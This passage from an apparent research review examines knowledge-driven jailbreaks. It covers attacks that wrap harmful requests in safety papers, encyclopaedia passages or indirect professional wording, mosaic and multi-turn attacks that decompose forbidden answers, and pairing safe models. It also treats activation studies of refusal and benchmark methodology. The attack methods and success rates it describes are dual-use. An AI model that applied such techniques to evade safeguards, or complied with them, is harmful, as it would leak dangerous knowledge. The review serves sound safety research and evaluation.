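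This also limits what general unlocking can mean. Qwen3-8B evidently remained cautious with a safety paper in the conversation, because a plain request after the paper still triggered alertness. The paper seems to work by making a particular kind of question look natural. But the experiment lacks a fourth condition, the reworded request without the paper, so it doesn't show whether the rewording needed the paper at all. The results of Luo and colleagues give some reason to think it often might not. Attention weights are also only correlated with refusal. The words around the harmful ones in a reworded request would draw some attention whether or not they caused the model to comply.

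Hung and colleagues also looked at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to have similar activations. The researchers plotted the activations from layer 24 as points in two dimensions, using a technique that tries to keep similar inputs close together.

Harmless questions formed one region of the map and openly harmful requests another. JARGON's opening questions fell among the harmless ones. Its attacking questions fell between the two regions, in what Hung and colleagues call a *gray zone*, where the model's decision to refuse becomes unreliable. Within this zone, the questions that drew the most harmful answers were closer to the harmful region than those that drew mild answers. That makes sense, because a question that moves too far from its harmful goal will get an innocent reply.

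The map illustrates the problem, but it is modest evidence for an explanation. It comes from one layer of one small model. Reducing points with thousands of coordinates to a flat map distorts some of the distances, so a question that appears "between" two groups may be there partly because of the reduction. The researchers also didn't move a question's activations into or out of the zone to see whether the answer changed. Finally, the map can't show what distance from the harmful region measures. The model might have represented the question as less harmful, or represented it as harmful and still failed to refuse.

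### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this ambiguity in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the activations of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and again slightly later, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn.

Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which the model made a mistake. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless ones. After the closing markers, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. The models therefore seem to encode whether a request is harmful before they encode whether to refuse it. Removing the closing markers lowered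 the refusal rate on openly harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3, and by less on the other two models.

To measure harmfulness in a new request, they compared its activation *h* with the average activation for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

harmfulness score = similarity(*h*, harmful average) − similarity(*h*, harmless average)

They averaged this over all layers. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful examples. They calculated a refusal score in the same way at the later point.

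The two scores could still measure the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues changed the activations directly. Subtracting one average from the other gives a *direction*, and adding that direction to the activations pushes the model towards harmfulness or towards refusal. Both pushes made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% and 100% of the time. The researchers then devised a test in which the two pushes should have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The push towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now classed the request as dangerous. The push towards refusal generally left the answer at "No". This is much better evidence than a map of activations, because the researchers changed the signal and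 the model's judgement changed with it.

A jailbreak could therefore work by keeping either the harmfulness score or the refusal score low. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds: strings of odd characters, templates, and rewordings that use ordinary persuasion techniques. The first two mostly lowered the refusal score, and in many cases the harmfulness score still indicated a harmful request. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. Among successful persuasion prompts, that score still indicated harm for 42% on Llama 2, 65% on Llama 3 and 75% on Qwen2, compared with 91% to 100% for odd characters. Persuasion therefore changed how the model classified the request in most of these cases on Llama 2 and in a sizeable minority on the other two models.

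Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *TrojanPraise*, divided the model's reading of an input differently, into its knowledge of the subject and its attitude towards it. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 2 7B. The attitude classifier learned to tell 500 descriptions of dangerous scenes from 500 of safe ones. For each of 20 harmful concepts, a separate knowledge classifier learned to tell definitions of that concept from definitions of a harmless one. A high attitude score means that the model represents the input as dangerous, and a high knowledge score means that the model still recognises the subject.

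They scored 80 prompts (20 harmful requests and three jailbroken versions of each) and sorted the answers by hand. All the failed prompts had high attitude scores. Prompts that got irrelevant nonsense had low knowledge scores, because the disguise had hidden the subject as well as the danger. This suggests that a jailbreak has to keep the subject recognisable while making it look safe. Keeping it recognisable should be easy in knowledge-driven jailbreaks, since they discuss the subject in plain and often expert language. However, this is an inference, because none of the 80 prompts used expert material.

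The two studies seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues found successful jailbreaks that the model still registered as harmful, whereas Xie and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks tended to have low attitude scores. This may be because Xie and colleagues measured at the very last piece of the input, near the point where Zhao and colleagues found a stronger signal of refusal than of harmfulness. The attitude score may therefore partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The same doubt applies to Lin and colleagues, who converted the middle layers of a model into words. After their attack, they found only positive or neutral words and none of the apologetic ones that usually precede a refusal. They concluded that the model had classified the question as harmless, but the lack of apologetic words could equally mean that the attack had removed only the refusal and the model still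 registered the question as harmful.

### Trust in expertise

Hung and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both start from the idea that models trust experts and scholarly sources. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) offers some independent support. Fuentes and Mueller compared activations for sentences in which the user claims long experience with those for sentences in which the user is a beginner, and used the difference to measure how expert a user seems to the model. On three small models, users scored higher when they named a profession relevant to the question than when they named an unrelated one, for nearly all of the 20 professions tested.

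Pushing the activations towards expertise also made answers more complex. When Llama 3 8B had to accept or reject job candidates, pushing them away from expertise cut the share it accepted from 95.3% to 41.2%. The score rises when the profession fits the question, which could help explain why a chemistry abstract weakens refusals mostly in chemistry. But Fuentes and Mueller did not test harmful requests, and a model may write for an expert without relaxing any safety rule.

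*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) shows a related effect on factual questions. Models were more likely to follow a suggested answer, even when it was wrong, if it was attributed to a more senior source, on a scale from medical students to board-certified physicians. This is also deference on facts, so it isn't direct evidence about refusals.

Expert language can also make refusal more likely. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine biology tasks alongside risky ones written to avoid obvious warning words. Systems that refused more of the risky tasks also refused more of the routine ones, possibly because both contain ordinary laboratory vocabulary that sets off the filters. Some of these refusals came from safeguards outside the model, as when Hung and colleagues received empty replies for virus papers. Technical language could therefore make a model more likely to answer a request that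 the filter in front of it then blocks.

General unlocking is harder to explain by expertise alone, because a specialist in jailbreaks has no particular need for advice on counterfeiting. The trust would have to extend to the whole practice of safety research, which is roughly what Hung and colleagues propose. The label experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation, since changing the stated purpose altered the results while the scholarly form stayed the same, but it fits equally well with a model inferring the user's intent.

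### Diluted attention

A paper adds a lot of harmless text, and a model might overlook harmful words within it. There is good evidence that this can happen. *LongGuard* (2026) measured attention in six guardrail models as the harmless text around an unsafe passage grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text). Attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. It did not fall when the added text only repeated the unsafe passage, so the harmless text caused the drop, not length alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found a similar decline as a model's own harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention moves away from unsafe words in several other kinds of jailbreak.

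In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how surrounding 80 harmful requests with long passages of harmless text on related topics affected refusals. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, because the model became worse at the task even though it refused less often. The position of the request in the text also made a large difference.

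Shah and colleagues also compared relevant text with random web code on Llama 3.1, and the random text had much less effect. If simple dilution explained the results, texts of equal length should have roughly equal effects. Shah and colleagues reply that a model largely ignores irrelevant text, so only relevant text can draw attention away from the request. That is plausible, but it means the effect depends mostly on relevance rather than length.

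Dilution is an even weaker explanation of the probing study. An abstract is a few hundred words long, far short of 32,000 tokens, and matching and mismatched abstracts are about the same length, so their different scores must come from their content. The Qwen3-8B control supports the same conclusion. Hung and colleagues nevertheless suggest dilution as one reason full papers produced more harmful answers than abstracts did. Both claims could be true if length has a further effect once the request already fits the discussion, but Hung and colleagues did not test that combination. They also suggest that a longer paper supplies more technical vocabulary for the model to imitate, which would explain the same ranking without any loss of attention.

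### Misjudged intent

The remaining possibility, which explains more of the results than dilution does, is that the paper leads the model to misjudge the user's intent. A matching abstract makes a dangerous question look like the next step in a specialist's work, and a jailbreak paper can make almost any harmful request look like an example for discussion. This also explains why relabelling a paper changed the outcome in the study by Lin and colleagues. Trust in expertise may be part of the same process, since a model that infers that the user is a professional has reason to infer a professional purpose.

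Measurements inside the model partly support the explanation that knowledge-driven jailbreaks make the model misread a harmful request as harmless. Of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested, persuasion is the most similar to a knowledge-driven jailbreak, because it also uses ordinary language and offers the model a reason to help. It was the only one that sometimes made a harmful request register internally as harmless. But on two of their three models, most of the successful persuasion prompts still registered as harmful and the model answered anyway, so misreading can't be the whole explanation even for persuasion. Uppaal and colleagues saw something similar in the outputs of GPT-5.4, which correctly classified requests that it had already answered too freely.

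Researchers could test this directly on models they have already used, such as Qwen3-8B. They would place a matching abstract, a mismatched abstract of equal length or nothing before each request, word the request plainly or academically, and record the harmfulness and refusal scores separately. If the harmfulness score falls, the abstract has changed how the model represents the request. If only the refusal score falls, the model still represents the request as harmful, and a monitor that reads its activations might catch requests the model fails to refuse.

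## Test sets generated from encyclopaedias and knowledge graphs

The experiments with research papers each used at most 100 harmful requests, mostly about familiar dangers such as weapons, fraud and malware. They don't show how a model would respond to dangers that only a pharmacist or a tax lawyer would recognise. Writing tests for these by hand would take experts a long time, so some researchers generate them from reference works. An encyclopaedia covers thousands of substances, diseases and financial products, and a language model can turn each entry into a test question.

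Tu and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that existing tests cover widely known subjects and miss rare ones. Zheng and colleagues add that most public test sets ask for harmful things openly, which current models easily detect, whereas a real attacker might ask indirectly and in professional language. A model could be weak on rare subjects but not on indirect wording, or the reverse, so it matters whether each test set varies the subject of its requests or their wording.

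### Wikipedia passages added to existing attacks

Tu and colleagues took 12,974 harmful prompts from six existing test sets and matched each one with the most similar passage, about 100 tokens long, in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They gave the prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been highly secure in earlier tests. Another Llama 2 7B model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 10, and they counted any score above 5 as a successful attack.

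Over 95% of the plain prompts failed. When the researchers added the matching passage, about 30% succeeded. They then rephrased each prompt that still failed, up to five times, which raised the number of successful prompts to 8,210, or 63%.

The rise from under 5% to about 30% is their best evidence that knowledge weakens refusals, but they did not test unrelated passages of the same length. The passage may have worked because it was relevant, or because any encyclopaedic text makes a request look more like homework. Shah and colleagues later compared related text with random web code, and their results suggest that relevance matters, though they used a different model and much longer texts.

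Another weakness is the judge, a small model of the same family as the target. Tu and colleagues report no comparison with human graders at this stage. Many of the passages concerned dangerous subjects, so a weak judge might have rated an answer as harmful when it merely summarised the passage. A 12% chance of success per rewrite would be enough to raise the total from 30% to 63% in five rounds, and some of that 12% could be the judge's mistakes.

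The subjects are also less specialised than the study's purpose suggests. One Chinese test set supplied 10,050 of the prompts, which GPT-4 translated into English. Annotators sorted all the prompts into 13 domains, one of which appears to be "unknown". About 70% concern policing and sociology. Six rarer domains (management, computer science, geography, pharmacy, physics and chemistry) supply only 91 test prompts in total. More than half of those concern management, and about one concerns chemistry.

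### A model that writes attacks from a passage

Tu and colleagues used the 8,210 successful prompts to train a Llama 2 7B model to turn a passage into an attack prompt. They tested it on eight models, all now several generations old, using passages from the six rarer domains. They compared it with PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that revise a prompt repeatedly against the target model. Their generator wrote each prompt once, without feedback. It had a higher success rate than both on five of the eight models, but the highest average harm score on only three. The comparison also put PAIR and AutoDAN at a disadvantage, because they normally start from a harmful question and here received an encyclopaedia passage.

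The published case study raises doubts about what the generator learned. Given a passage about an adventure game, the generator copied it and added an unrelated dialogue about stealing private information from a phone. GPT-4 refused, Llama 2 7B described the dialogue as part of the game, and Vicuna 7B wrote a muddled plan in which nobody obtains any information. Nothing about the game helps with the theft, although Tu and colleagues present the example as innocuous knowledge becoming an attack. The passage looks like padding, and the dialogue relies on a character who has agreed to obey every command, a technique closer to an invented persona than to a knowledge-driven jailbreak.

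Their relevance measure would not detect this problem, because it counts the words that a prompt shares with its passage. A prompt that copies the passage therefore scores high whatever the request. For example, a quiz question that repeated a paragraph about Canberra and then asked for the boiling point of water would score well.

Tu and colleagues also gave the generator 100 Wikipedia articles on hazardous materials and asked two people, whom they call human experts, to write attacks from the same articles. The two sets of attacks had similar harm scores on seven of the eight models, and the generator's scored higher on Vicuna. Both people had worked on language-model safety for at least a year, but their degrees were in computer science, and a chemist might have asked for quite different things.

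### The test with a defensive prompt

Tu and colleagues repeated the main test with a *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer) that told each model to put safety before helpfulness. The table gives their generator's averages over the rarer domains, with harm again scored from 0 to 10.

| Target model | Success, no defence | Success, defensive prompt | Harm, no defence | Harm, defensive prompt |
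|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawChat 7B | 47% | 77% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| FinanceChat 7B | 43% | 83% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 64% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31% | 54% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68% | 85% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 67% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 47% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 72% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With the defence, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 15% to 72%, but the two figures come from different graders. GPT-4o judged success in the undefended test, and an older classifier judged it in the defended one. Success rates for PAIR and AutoDAN also rose on every model, with AutoDAN's going from 2% to 73% on GPT-4. It is much more likely that the classifier overcounted successes than that a request for caution made all eight models more vulnerable to all three attacks.

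The harm scores are a fairer comparison because the same version of GPT-4o assigned them in both tests. They fell for six models and rose for the two Llama 2 chat models. GPT-4's average stayed near 1, which is hard to reconcile with a 72% rate of seriously harmful answers. The defensive prompt probably helped overall, most clearly on Vicuna and Mistral, although the averages could include a few very harmful answers.

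Other figures in the study are inconsistent. The text gives the generator a success rate of 89% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for management, but the table for the same test gives 29%. For all the rarer domains together, the text gives 80% and the table 22%. The figures in the text may come from an earlier grader. In the defended test, PAIR's average on GPT-3.5 Turbo is listed as 27%, but it scored 41%, 90% and 95% in three of the six domains, so its average would be about 38% even if it had scored zero in the other three. These discrepancies make the success rates unsafe to quote without the harm scores.

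### Prompts built from Wikidata

Zheng and colleagues chose the subjects first, then wrote prompts to suit them. They used Wikidata, the knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia, to collect entries in medicine, finance, law and education. In medicine, for example, they began with the entries for medicine, disease and medication, then followed links such as "part of" for up to three steps.

For each entry, a language model without safety training wrote two openly harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as fraud and invasion of privacy. The researchers filtered these with two scores. The first came from an IBM classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe:

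harm score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

They kept prompts that scored at least 0.9. The second score was *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a prompt of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Zheng and colleagues discarded any prompt with a perplexity above 40, meaning that it was harder to predict than a series of choices between 40 equally likely tokens. They did this because clumsy or garbled prompts would not resemble what people type. A language model then reworded the remaining prompts in indirect, specialist terms.

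To keep the graph manageable, the researchers used only entries that link to many language editions of Wikipedia, which works against the aim of covering rare knowledge. The threshold was 80 editions in medicine, 25 in law and education, and 20 in finance, so a rare disease with articles in 30 languages would not qualify. Their published examples concern boarding schools, personal finance and the right to food, which are not obscure topics.

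They tested 200 prompts of each kind on six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They later tested Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as well. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three judge models agreed that the answer fulfilled the harmful request. The first three rows of the table are public test sets of general harmful requests.

| Prompts | Average success, first six models | Average success, three newer models |
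|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| HarmfulQA | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Wikidata, openly harmful | 15.2% | 5.0% |
| Wikidata, indirect | 61.6% | 17.3% |
| Wikidata, indirect and kept because they had worked | 84.9% | 26.5% |

The wording of the prompts evidently affected success much more than their field did. The openly harmful Wikidata prompts succeeded slightly more often than the average of the three general test sets on the first six models (15.2% against 12.0%) and slightly less often on the newer ones (5.0% against 6.7%). Indirect prompts succeeded more often than open ones on all nine models, with success rates roughly quadrupling on the first six and more than tripling on the newer ones. The StrongREJECT grader ranked the three Wikidata sets in the same order on the first six models, with averages of 18.8%, 69.4% and 85.5%.

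Some of the indirect prompts may not have warranted a refusal. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to check that each rewrite kept its harmful intent, but that intent is clearer in some published examples than in others. An openly harmful prompt about the right to food became a question about how campaigners might sway officials and deepen inequality, which a political scientist could plausibly ask. In other examples the harmful aim is still obvious. If many rewrites were like the food example, some of the answers counted as successful attacks were reasonable responses to ambiguous questions.

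### What the selected prompts can show

The selected set contains only indirect prompts that had already worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The software rewrote each prompt up to ten times, stopping when a rewrite succeeded. Zheng and colleagues say they used the target's answers only to decide when to stop, but they also describe using information about failures to guide the next rewrite.

None of the nine models in the table was used to select the prompts, so the 84.9% is good evidence that a prompt that works on a small open-weight model often works on commercial ones too. The 61.6% for the unselected set is a better guide to how often models answer indirect specialist requests, although those prompts had also been repeatedly rewritten against Llama.

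Prompts that failed on Llama often worked on other models. Rewriting succeeded on Llama for 29% to 43% of prompts, depending on the field. If the 200 unselected prompts contained a similar share of successes, those that failed on Llama must have worked on the other six models about half the time. A developer who discarded every prompt that one model refused would lose many useful tests.

On the newer models, the same selected prompts succeeded far less often than the earlier average, at 22% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, so such percentages go out of date quickly. Both rates are still several times the rate for the openly harmful prompts, so wording still makes a difference, though a smaller one than before.

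The knowledge graph itself did little to help prompts get answers. Zheng and colleagues compared plain rewriting with rewriting that also drew on neighbouring entries in the graph. With up to ten attempts, plain rewriting succeeded on 28.3% of prompts and rewriting with graph context on 25.8%. With up to 30 attempts, the figures were 42.2% and 37.9%. Alternating between the two did slightly better than either, at 29.0% and 45.1%. The graph was more useful for variety, since prompts written with its help repeated one another's phrasing less. The researchers also used these prompts as training examples for refusals, with some success.

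### Test sets built from professional codes

Zheng and colleagues contrast their automatic method with test sets that rely heavily on manual work, though in the two best-known examples, language models wrote the prompts and people checked them.

To build *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 write 1,800 requests that would breach the American Medical Association's nine ethical principles, such as a request for help in faking a medical licence. The researchers edited the poor ones. Twenty-five doctors then each judged a random sample of 25 requests, so doctors saw at most about a third of the set.

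*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to finance and law, using the codes of the CFA Institute and the American Bar Association. Models often refused to write the harmful prompts, so the researchers used jailbreaks to obtain 3,000 candidates. They kept the 2,635 prompts that three annotators all agreed broke a named rule (an appendix gives 2,652). The annotators needed a bachelor's degree, coursework in the field and at least 90% in an ethics quiz, but no professional licence. Even so, annotation cost more than $18,000, which explains the appeal of automatic methods.

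Some doubtful cases remain even after careful checking. One published TRIDENT prompt is a request for a memo encouraging a legal team to be more aggressive in cross-examination, which some trial lawyers would probably call ordinary advocacy.

Unlike the Wikipedia and Wikidata prompts, both sets test whether a model will help a professional deceive a client or neglect a patient. Answering such requests may take little expertise, since a dishonest adviser who wants to hide a conflict of interest already knows finance. A model that refuses all of them could still explain a dangerous drug interaction to anyone who asks.

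### Specialist models and specialist language

Hui and colleagues tested 19 models on their prompts without any attack, and two judge models scored the answers from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the safest, and several models trained for law or finance were the least safe. Han and colleagues likewise found that medical models complied more than safety-trained general models.

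As far as Han and colleagues knew, the medical models had received no safety training. Their average scores ranged from 1.78 to 3.78 on general harmful requests unrelated to medicine, and from 1.90 to 2.98 on the GPT-4 half of the medical requests. The models were therefore willing to help with most kinds of harm, and their specialist knowledge need not be what made them less safe.

Han and colleagues also trained three medical models on examples of refusals. Training on 900 general examples made the models safer on medical requests, and training on 900 medical examples helped more. This suggests that learning to refuse familiar dangers carries over only partly to specialist ones. It is some of the better evidence that specialist coverage matters, because the two sets of examples were the same size but differed in subject.

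Specialist language may have a separate effect. Both general and medical models complied more with requests written by GPT-4 than with those written by Llama 2. Han and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-4 used more medical jargon. This explanation fits the results for indirect Wikidata prompts, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 also wrote different requests, so jargon was not the only difference.

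A better test would phrase each request, harmful or harmless, in both plain and technical language. *CARES*, a medical test set of over 18,000 prompts, comes closer, with four levels of harm and four prompting styles, including direct and indirect requests. The harmless prompts matter because a model can do well on harmful ones by refusing anything that sounds medical. Hui and colleagues checked for over-refusal and found rates below 1.2%, but they used ordinary professional questions, such as calculations from financial reports, which few models would mistake for misconduct.

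### Whether rare subjects are less safe

Zheng and colleagues also ran the TRIDENT prompts on their three newer models. The average success rate was 6.0%, compared with 5.0% for their own openly harmful prompts and 6.7% for AdvBench. These results suggest that a model that refuses openly harmful requests about everyday crime also refuses them about medicine, finance and law. The generated sets show a weakness in how models respond to indirect professional wording, but they provide little evidence that specialist subjects are poorly protected in themselves.

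That idea could still be true of rare subjects, which these sets barely cover. Zheng and colleagues could test it with data they already have, because they know how many language editions of Wikipedia cover each entry. They could lower the threshold, keep the prompt wording fixed, and see whether refusals become less common as the entries become more obscure.

Specialists would, however, need to grade the answers about rare hazards, because a judge model may have as little information about these hazards as the target model does. If neither model identifies the danger, the judge will mark a harmful answer as safe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a newer set of high-risk medical queries, used human experts only for curation and safety validation.

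## Drawing the answer from the model's own memory

Generated test sets use a reference work to choose the subject of a question. Attacks that rely on historical or connected facts need no outside material, because they build on the target model's own answers. Each answer may be harmless by itself, so it is hard to say which one the model should have withheld. It can also be hard to tell whether the harmful knowledge came from the target or from the attacker's software.

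### Filters that check one answer at a time

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked what a provider could guarantee by checking a model's outputs. They described a filter as a function that leaves permitted texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Many filters judge text by its meaning, for example by blocking instructions for tax fraud. The researchers proved that no such filter can be perfect if the user can choose how the model encodes its answer.

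The proof needs two assumptions. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes, and a forbidden text still counts as forbidden after the rewriting if the user can reverse it. Suppose a player asks the quiz assistant, which must not name Australia's capital, to move every letter of its answer one place along the alphabet. It replies "Dbocfssb". The filter should block this, because the player can easily turn it back into "Canberra". But for every innocent text, some rewriting would produce it from a forbidden one, and the provider doesn't know which rewritings the user has in mind, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

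This is a worst-case result, and a filter could still stop most harmful answers. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models often make mistakes when following such instructions, though tools such as code interpreters help. The proof also concerns codes, which knowledge-driven jailbreaks don't need.

Their other argument, which is more relevant here, concerns splitting a forbidden request across separate conversations, which they call a *mosaic prompt*. Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let the parts of a forbidden answer through, because each part is acceptable on its own. The user has to know how the parts fit together, but the model may explain that too. The researchers conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

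### How leakage adds up

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) quantified the mosaic argument in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* by measuring how much a set of answers helps an attacker work out a forbidden fact, whether or not any one answer states it.

Suppose a model must not reveal a secret colour, which is equally likely to be red, yellow, green or blue. The attacker asks whether it is a warm colour, and the model says yes, which leaves red and yellow. The attacker then asks whether the name has more than four letters, and the model says no, which on its own would leave red and blue. Together, the two answers leave only red.

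Information theory measures this in *bits*, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely options:

information = log₂(belief afterwards / belief beforehand)

Either answer alone raises the attacker's belief in red from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of log₂(2), or one bit. Together, the two answers raise it from 1/4 to 1, a gain of log₂(4), or two bits. A filter that let each answer leak up to one bit would let both through.

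Glukhov and colleagues adjust this measure because it treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% like a rise from 10% to 90%, though only the second leaves the attacker confident. Their *impermissible information leakage* multiplies the information by the attacker's final belief in the forbidden answer:

leakage = belief afterwards × log(belief afterwards / belief beforehand)

In the colour example, with the logarithm still in base 2, one answer scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the pair scores 1 × 2 = 2.

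They then suppose that a filter keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below a limit, ε. If an attacker asks k questions in separate conversations, their theorem gives

total leakage ≤ kε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

The last term disappears in simple cases, such as a model whose answers are fixed. The limit ε must hold whatever the attacker already knows. If an attacker has narrowed the colours to two, the next answer raises the probability they give the right one from 1/2 to 1, which scores 1 × 1 = 1. A filter that lets these answers through therefore has an ε of at least 1, and the ceiling for two answers is at least 2, the amount that leaks in the example.

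Leakage can be lower than the ceiling. For example, two answers that rule out the same colours leak no more than either would alone. But the provider can promise only that leakage will not exceed the ceiling, which rises with every question.

### The cost to honest users

A provider that wants to cap the total has to lower the limit per answer as the number of questions grows. Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that does this by chance. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply, where

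t = ε / (worst-case leakage of one answer), up to a maximum of 1

One answer about the colour can leak 1 unit of information. To limit the total leak over ten questions to 1 unit, the provider has to set ε at 0.1, so the filter withholds nine answers out of ten. This applies to honest users too, so the model's expected usefulness on those questions falls to a tenth of what it would be without the filter.

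A more general theorem caps how much an honest user can learn through any filter that respects such a limit. The cap is strictest when the honest question closely resembles the malicious one, so honest users with dual-use questions stand to lose the most.

The theory is more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it, because to calculate ε, a provider would need a list of forbidden answers and an estimate of what every possible attacker already believes. The researchers compare the situation to the early history of data privacy, when organisations removed names from datasets but others could still identify people by combining the remaining details.

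They also ran an experiment with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model, flags as unsafe. They measured a small attacking model's confidence in the correct option before and after it questioned a larger target model through that guardrail. Average leakage was higher with decomposition than with PAIR in all four comparisons. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, it was 0.95 against 0.43 on biology and 0.48 against 0.32 on chemistry, though the chemistry difference is small enough to be due to chance. A typical attack had about six exchanges, and Mistral's biology attacks triggered the guardrail an average of 0.34 times with decomposition and 1.15 times with PAIR.

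The before-and-after design accounts for what the attacking model could answer at the start, which most jailbreak studies do not do. But picking the right option from a list is much easier than writing a usable answer.

### Two models that are each safe

An attacker can also combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies with them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes an attacker who has access to several models, chooses a model and a prompt at each turn based on all earlier outputs, and succeeds if any output meets a malicious condition. Many harmful tasks include a difficult but harmless part, which the attacker can give to the capable model, leaving the easy, harmful part to the weaker one. The capable model never produces anything it should have refused, so even perfect refusal training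 would not prevent the harm.

The main test used 300 programming tasks, each of which called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Two controls used each model alone, the first with a single prompt and the second with the task split in two and both halves given to the same model. Splitting the task was not enough by itself. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2.0% of tasks with one prompt and 3.3% with the split, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none either way, while the two models together succeeded on 42.7%.

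Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B from 25.3% to 31.3%. All these models are now old, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the exercises, which may have favoured tasks that Claude models do well. GPT-4 graded the code, but the rise from about 3% to 43% is too large to attribute to lenient grading, since GPT-4 also scored the controls.

In this test the strong model contributed ordinary, competent code and recalled nothing dangerous, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model will reveal a forbidden fact in pieces.

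Jones and colleagues also point out that their definition of misuse would cover an attacker who could produce the harmful output unaided and had a model copy it. The test is therefore informative only if the attacker's own abilities are limited. The attacker in their study followed a fixed plan and used weak models. In later studies the attacker is often a capable language model that will answer harmful questions itself, so it is important to check what it could have done alone.

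### Conversations that begin with history

Ding and colleagues tested TombRaider, their attack that starts with history and moves to the present day, on six models and twelve categories of harm, using GPT-4o to conduct the conversation. Within five rounds, it succeeded 94.1% of the time on Llama 3.2, 98.9% on GPT-4o, and 100% on Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. On DeepSeek-V3, longer conversations succeeded much more often, as the success rate within three rounds ranged from 0% to 53.4% depending on the category.

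They then added either a reminder to behave responsibly or examples of refusals to the target's prompt. Neither defence involves a separate guardrail. The attack's success rate fell to between 55.4% and 93.0%. According to the introduction, competing attacks typically fell below 10% under these defences, but in the results only PAIR did, and only on four of the six models. Red Queen, another multi-turn attack, still succeeded between 18.7% and 44.9% of the time.

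Two people graded the answers, which avoids the usual problems with using models as judges, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, both were researchers on the project, and they only had to decide whether an answer was harmful. In some categories, such as financial advice, legal opinions and unverified health advice, a fairly ordinary answer might count as harmful.

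It is also unclear how much the historical opening mattered. TombRaider has versions that begin with a work of art or a formal debate. When Ding and colleagues removed the phrases that tied each question to the model's previous answers, the six models refused between 21.7% and 79.8% of the time, which suggests that continuity is important. But the main comparisons do not test a historical opening against an equally gradual one on another subject, so gradual escalation might have worked just as well without any history.

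The target model wrote the final answer in these conversations, so to that extent the knowledge was its own. But GPT-4o wrote the questions, and a leading question can contain part of its answer. When the target was also GPT-4o, the attacking model already had the same knowledge as the target.

### Connected facts

Several attacks approach a forbidden subject through the facts around it. ActorAttack (2024), an early example, used people and things connected with the subject. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities*, divided harmful tasks into smaller pieces of knowledge and combined the target model's replies. They report a success rate about 10% higher than the best earlier attacks, and better resistance to further safety training. They attribute this resistance to the fact that the attack doesn't depend on any particular wording. They also report richer,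 more detailed answers, but combining several replies would be expected to add detail, and the added detail doesn't show that the answers are true.

The most successful attack of this kind is CKA-Agent, which Wei and colleagues present in *The Trojan Knowledge*. A version of Qwen3-32B that no longer refuses requests asks the target a series of individually harmless questions, adapts to the replies, and writes the final answer itself. The researchers tested the attack on 288 goals, 126 from HarmBench and 162 from the StrongREJECT test set, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. An answer counted as a full success only if it was detailed enough to enable the goal directly, a stricter standard than many studies use.

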